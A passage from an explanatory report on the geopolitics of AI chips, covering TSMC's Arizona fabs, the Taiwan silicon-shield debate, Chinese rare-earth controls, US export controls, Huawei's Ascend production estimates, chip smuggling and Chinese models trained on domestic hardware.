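These estimates largely omit the effects on AI itself. Bloomberg's model counts lost production, trade and market confidence, but not losses from slower AI progress. Bloomberg warns that American markets and investment rely heavily on optimism about AI, so a real crisis could cause a larger financial shock than the one it modelled.

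### Subsidies, tariffs and the Arizona fabs

The United States has used both subsidies and tariffs to bring chipmaking back to the country. In November 2024, the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS and Science Act, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grants were worth about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to invest in Arizona. TSMC has since raised its planned investment to $265 billion, for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre.

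Donald Trump's administration has relied more on tariffs. Earlier in 2026, Taiwan agreed to invest more in the United States in return for lower tariffs on its exports. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that uncertainty remains because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that chip tariffs were coming for companies that do not make chips in the United States. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese chip packaging company ASE, said of manufacturing abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

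tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, give the state of the first three fabs.

| Arizona fab | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4, a version of the 5-nanometre node | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nanometres | installing machines; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
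| Fab 3 | N2 (2 nanometres) and its successor A16 | first machines due in September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |

TSMC began building its fourth Arizona fab in March 2026 and its fifth on 4 December. The fifth has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), although plans for the site now include A14, a future manufacturing process.

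TSMC's Fab 1 in Arizona can make logic dies for chips of the B200's generation. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona cannot make their dies until Fab 2 opens, almost five years after TSMC started 3-nanometre production in Taiwan. Dies made in Arizona still have to be flown to Asia for TSMC's advanced packaging, because its two American packaging plants are not ready.

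A reasonable guess is that 5 to 10% of leading wafer production has moved to the United States, and none of TSMC's advanced packaging. Nobody has published the share, but it can be roughly estimated from a statement by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who said at the December ceremony that the Arizona site would make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If each chip measures 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, the formulas in the manufacturing section give about 600 good dies per wafer. Apple's chips would then take about 167,000 wafers, or 5% of a year's supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. The millions of server processors that AMD has shipped from Arizona would add to this, and smaller Apple chips would reduce it.

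Lutnick gave a lower figure at the ceremony, saying that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in America. That was probably the share before Fab 1 opened. Lutnick expects it to rise to 40% and then 50%, and Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Trump's date looks unrealistic because Fab 3 is due only by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* also argues that American production is unlikely to grow fast enough to matter in the AI competition with China, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

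### Japan, Europe and South Korea

Japan has gone further than Europe in attracting advanced production. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese fab from 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The Japanese government also funds Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan. Rapidus has not made earlier generations of chips, so its progress will show how quickly a newcomer can acquire a foundry's know-how.

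TSMC is building a plant in Germany with local partners and public subsidies, but it will make older types of chip for cars and industry. Such a plant protects carmakers from a shortage but does little for AI. The European Commission sent an official to Taiwan's chip trade fair in September to promote a second European Chips Act.

South Korea starts from a stronger position because it has two of the three HBM makers and Samsung's foundry. The government supports them mainly through tax credits for new plants, and wants to build an AI hardware industry like Taiwan's, with companies that make servers and other parts as well as chips. If this succeeds, AI companies would have a second source of complete systems, but more of the supply chain would be concentrated in another country with a hostile neighbour.

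Taiwan's government has supported investment abroad within limits. After TSMC announced its latest expansion in the United States in July, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

### The dispute over the silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan have argued that chips protect the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. They argue that an attack would do so much damage to the world's chip supply that China would hesitate to start one and other countries would come to Taiwan's defence. If that is right, every fab that TSMC builds abroad makes Taiwan a little less safe.

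Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, thinks the "silicon shield" theory is overstated. In an interview reported by NOWnews, Young doubts that countries would send troops just to secure chips, and points out that Taiwan's position in the chain of islands off China's coast gives its allies other reasons to defend it. Young adds that TSMC dislikes the term, since a shield is usually the first thing an attacker hits. Young also suggests that in an extreme case the United States might destroy TSMC's Taiwanese fabs during an invasion and rely on those in Arizona.

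Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, questions whether chips influence Beijing. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI, and President Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to unification. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. They would have little reason to do that if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its fabs. Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance mainly for Washington. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that US dependence on Taiwan could become a trap.

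Supporters of the theory can point to the cost for China, which Bloomberg puts at 8.9% of GDP in a blockade and 11% in a war. Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade loss to the shortage of chips. But China's dependence on trade through the Taiwan Strait is also a deterrent, and would remain one even if TSMC moved all its fabs to Arizona. A Washington think tank found that China would suffer badly if that trade stopped, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

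Chips seem to affect how much help Taiwan can expect from the United States, which has an interest in protecting its own supply. The new American fabs will slowly reduce that interest. For the rest of this decade, a war over Taiwan would be a disaster for American AI companies, because perhaps a tenth of leading-edge production at most will have moved to the United States and packaging will still be in Asia.

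### China's leverage over rare earths and other minerals

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chipmaking machines also use strong magnets to move wafers into position. China is also a major supplier of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some power chips and in the optical links between server racks.

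China has used its position as a supplier of critical minerals to respond to American policy. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for new American restrictions on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October it extended the controls to more elements and, for the first time, to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied the same kind of rule to chips.

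After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended that month's rules for a year. In November 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. China still requires licences to export the seven rare earths and still bans exports for American military use. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China had extended a pause without giving up its system of export controls.

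Rare earths probably give less long-term leverage than chips. A refinery is expensive and polluting, but it is much easier to copy than a leading fab, and manufacturers need small enough quantities to stockpile. In the short term, the leverage is strong because few refineries exist outside China. Bloomberg expects China would ban exports of critical minerals and magnets immediately in a war, and its $10.6 trillion damage estimate excludes the effects of such a ban.

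## Export controls and China's own AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep leading AI chips out of China, which makes China the best available test of how much AI depends on them. Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and its flagship chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), rates China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models but far behind in semiconductors. Most of the evidence suggests that China has stayed close in models because its developers have kept getting leading chips, rather than because good models need such chips less than US policymakers assumed.

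### Controls on chips, machines and memory

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence. Its rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so BIS can stop TSMC from making AI chips for a Chinese company.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines on 7 October 2022. The chip controls applied to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which had slower links. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the limit on links with one on performance density, which is roughly a chip's speed divided by its die area. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop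 companies from shipping chips to China through a third country.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export controls. It does arithmetic only about 15% as fast as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is higher, so it generates text well. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In December 2024, BIS added HBM to the controls. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, whose members can receive American technology only under licence (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). Chinese companies had expected the HBM rule and, by Epoch AI's estimate, stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months before it took effect.

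The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

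US policy on selling Nvidia's weaker chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, and in July it reversed course. By August, Beijing was warning Chinese companies against the H20 on security and quality grounds, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The administration later allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a much faster chip. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China too, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

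### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies that could not import leading chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this business. It requires a licence for chips in any data centre outside the United States that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832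 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by current standards. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would be about five months on a cluster that size, and the leading Chinese models of 2026 are much larger.

The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were selling such services before it took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need licences too, with exceptions for some American companies. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

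The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales. BIS now argues that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which would mean that years of apparently legal business violated the rule.

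### Bills before Congress

Most of the controls are agency rules, which a president can loosen or stop enforcing. In early December 2026, leaders of both parties agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the bills.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits Chinese use of chips abroad |
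| Chip Security Act | requires a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips |
| MATCH Act | restricts more chipmaking machines and presses allies to adopt the same controls |

The MATCH Act matters most for China's own chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its 7-nanometre chips with ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. The version of the bill introduced in April would have banned sales of the more advanced DUV machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers cannot service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can. An early version of the bill would have ended this servicing, while the latest would require American permission for it.

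Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments. If the talks failed, they would impose the controls on foreign companies directly. Writing the controls into law would also stop a future president from trading them away.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Venkat Somala's 2026 study for Epoch AI, *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimates Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips from its supply of memory. Each type of Ascend chip needs a particular kind of memory, so Somala worked out how many chips could be made with the memory from each source.

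The 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks hold 16 gigabytes each. Somala assumed that 80% of them went to Huawei, giving it 166 million gigabytes. Huawei needed about 122 million gigabytes for production in late 2024 and 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million would fill 350,000 Ascend 910C chips at 128 gigabytes each, or 280,000 if a fifth of the packages fail. Huawei also bought smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

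The other chips use memory from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, from the smaller XMC, or from smugglers. The H100-equivalents in each row of the table are calculated from the chips' peak speeds and the study's total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | probably low-power DRAM from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
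| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The share could be as high as 6% within the study's uncertainty range.

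The total of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the study. The mix is less certain, and Somala calls the smuggling figures highly speculative. The total is also generous to Huawei's chips, because it counts peak speed and ignores the company's weaker software.

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Foreign suppliers also made many of the logic dies in earlier Ascends. According to the study, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, despite the controls.

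### Why memory is the limit now and chip speed later

SMIC can make enough logic dies. Huawei shrank the die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to improve the yield. At the 64 good dies per wafer calculated earlier for that size, the 1.07 million 950s, with two dies each, would take about 33,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even at half that yield, a year's supply of dies would take less than two months of SMIC's capacity.

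HBM is much scarcer. CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month to make it at the end of 2025, although SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. To show how this limit changes, Somala compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
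| Total arithmetic speed | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. As Chinese HBM production grows, the memory gap shrinks, but the gap in speed per gigabyte more than triples, so Huawei's total stays at around 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei's total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

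Chip speed becomes the bigger problem because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030. Huawei plans to release new generations of chips in late 2027 and late 2028, each twice as fast as the one before. Most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both make good yields harder to reach.

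Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, its name for stacking two layers of logic, in its Ascend chips from 2030. It already uses the technique in phone chips, which are easier to stack because they are small and run cool. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a much denser manufacturing process.

Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

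### One chip for prefill, another for decode

Huawei used its scarce HBM where it helps most. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, which peak at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second.

For the 70-billion-parameter model from the inference section, prefill of a 10,000-token prompt takes at least 1.4 seconds on either the 950PR or the 950DT. The 950PR's slow memory hardly matters here, because the chip reads the model's weights only once, which takes 44 milliseconds. In decode, where memory speed is the limit, a single user gets at most 23 tokens per second on the 950PR and 57 on the 950DT, compared with 48 on the H100.

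Huawei may compete on price in decode. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000. At those prices, the two chips would provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The 950DT's price is a guess, and Nvidia's software usually makes better use of its chips than Huawei's does.

Huawei also links more chips together than Nvidia does, with 8,192 in its new Atlas 950 system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This could suit mixture-of-experts models, but distant chips share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge the system.

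### Smuggled chips

Chinese developers also use smuggled Nvidia chips. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate of the chips diverted from legal supply chains with an estimate of the smuggled chips that reached users in China. The two should agree, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

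Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China starts from indictments and press investigations. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up about 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore reduced the figure, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at 530,000 H100-equivalents.

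The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number each one sells, which gives about 700,000 chips.

The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the biggest unknown. Suppose 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is 250,000, but if they detect 10%, it is 2 million.

Trade records also point to smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes openly bought restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts. It documented only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, but most of the buyers have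 ties to the government and the defence industry.

### Each country's share of AI compute

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute. Legal imports and domestic production come to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips bring the total close to 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A similar estimate based on customs records is that about 10% of all AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. Neither estimate of China's share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

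China's data centres are also smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) bases this estimate on company statements and satellite images, including the cooling equipment they show. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

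Horinger's servers and network draw 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's GB200 needs about 840 watts, so Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power for the same computing. But Goujon and colleagues rate China ahead of the G7 in energy, and China can power inefficient chips more easily than it can make enough of them.

### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips already run popular models for users, but there is much less evidence that they can pretrain one. In 2025, encouraged by Chinese officials, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

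DeepSeek V4 runs inference on Huawei's Ascend 950, which a developer's blog post, *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, treats as a stress test for Chinese chips. Press reports have claimed that DeepSeek also trains on Ascends, but the company has not confirmed this in its technical reports, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Among the leading developers that Hugging Face checked, only Z.ai (Zhipu) had documented training on Ascends.

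Cunningham reports that another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. That many chips could plausibly supply enough compute. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20% utilisation, 50,000 chips that are 80% as fast as an H100 would take about nine days. Keeping that many chips running together on immature software is harder, as DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows.

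DeepSeek is still investing in Ascends. It reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). They would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as Horinger has now. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

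Other Chinese developers rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule is likely to hurt them most. Moonshot AI has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July. According to a source quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects to take a year or more between models if it loses all its foreign computing capacity, because data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. The source thought Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has since been trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

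Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its November release date, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. The model was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation of their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects these blocks to slow minor updates first, while the limits on renting chips mainly affect the pretraining of new flagships. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

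The delays are some of the best evidence that China's leading models have depended on American chips, but the reports of them come from anonymous sources, and two restrictions tightened at about the same time. Chips may also not be the only route to better models. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design made it as good as models three or four times that size.

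### The dispute over the controls

Supporters argue that the controls preserve an American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since those chips would equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is roughly true of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone, but a hundred times its actual output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

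The chip shortage has also affected Chinese companies' customers. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it admitted that the service was extremely slow, and other Chinese developers limited usage or dropped connections, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The article suggests that Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly so that foreign companies can run the models on chips the developers cannot buy.

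Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI GPUs in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect that to fall to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. More customers would help Huawei improve its software, which is probably its most fixable weakness. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it, and Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips could do the same for Huawei.

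Selling more American chips may not prevent China from developing its own. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed it, and Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, four years before the broad US export controls. Without government pressure, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. This supports the view of the controls' critics that open sales would take customers from Huawei, but Beijing can block those sales.

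The controls have cost American companies little so far. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in the China region were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. While demand exceeds supply, it can sell other customers the chips that China would have bought. The cost would rise if the shortage ended. Makers of chipmaking machines have more to lose. ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

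Evasion has weakened the controls considerably. Smuggled Nvidia chips, the HBM stockpile, TSMC's wafers and rented data centres all gave Chinese developers computing power that Washington meant to deny them. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a buyer cannot count on getting tens of thousands at once for a large cluster. The HBM stockpile will also run out in 2026, so the controls on memory may affect China more in the next two years than they have until now.

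Both sides could be right, at different times. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects the move to domestic chips to make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If the most important AI advances come before 2030, a lead in chips will matter most while China is still short of memory and advanced machines. If they come in the 2030s, Chinese factories will have had longer to catch up, and the critics' argument will be stronger.
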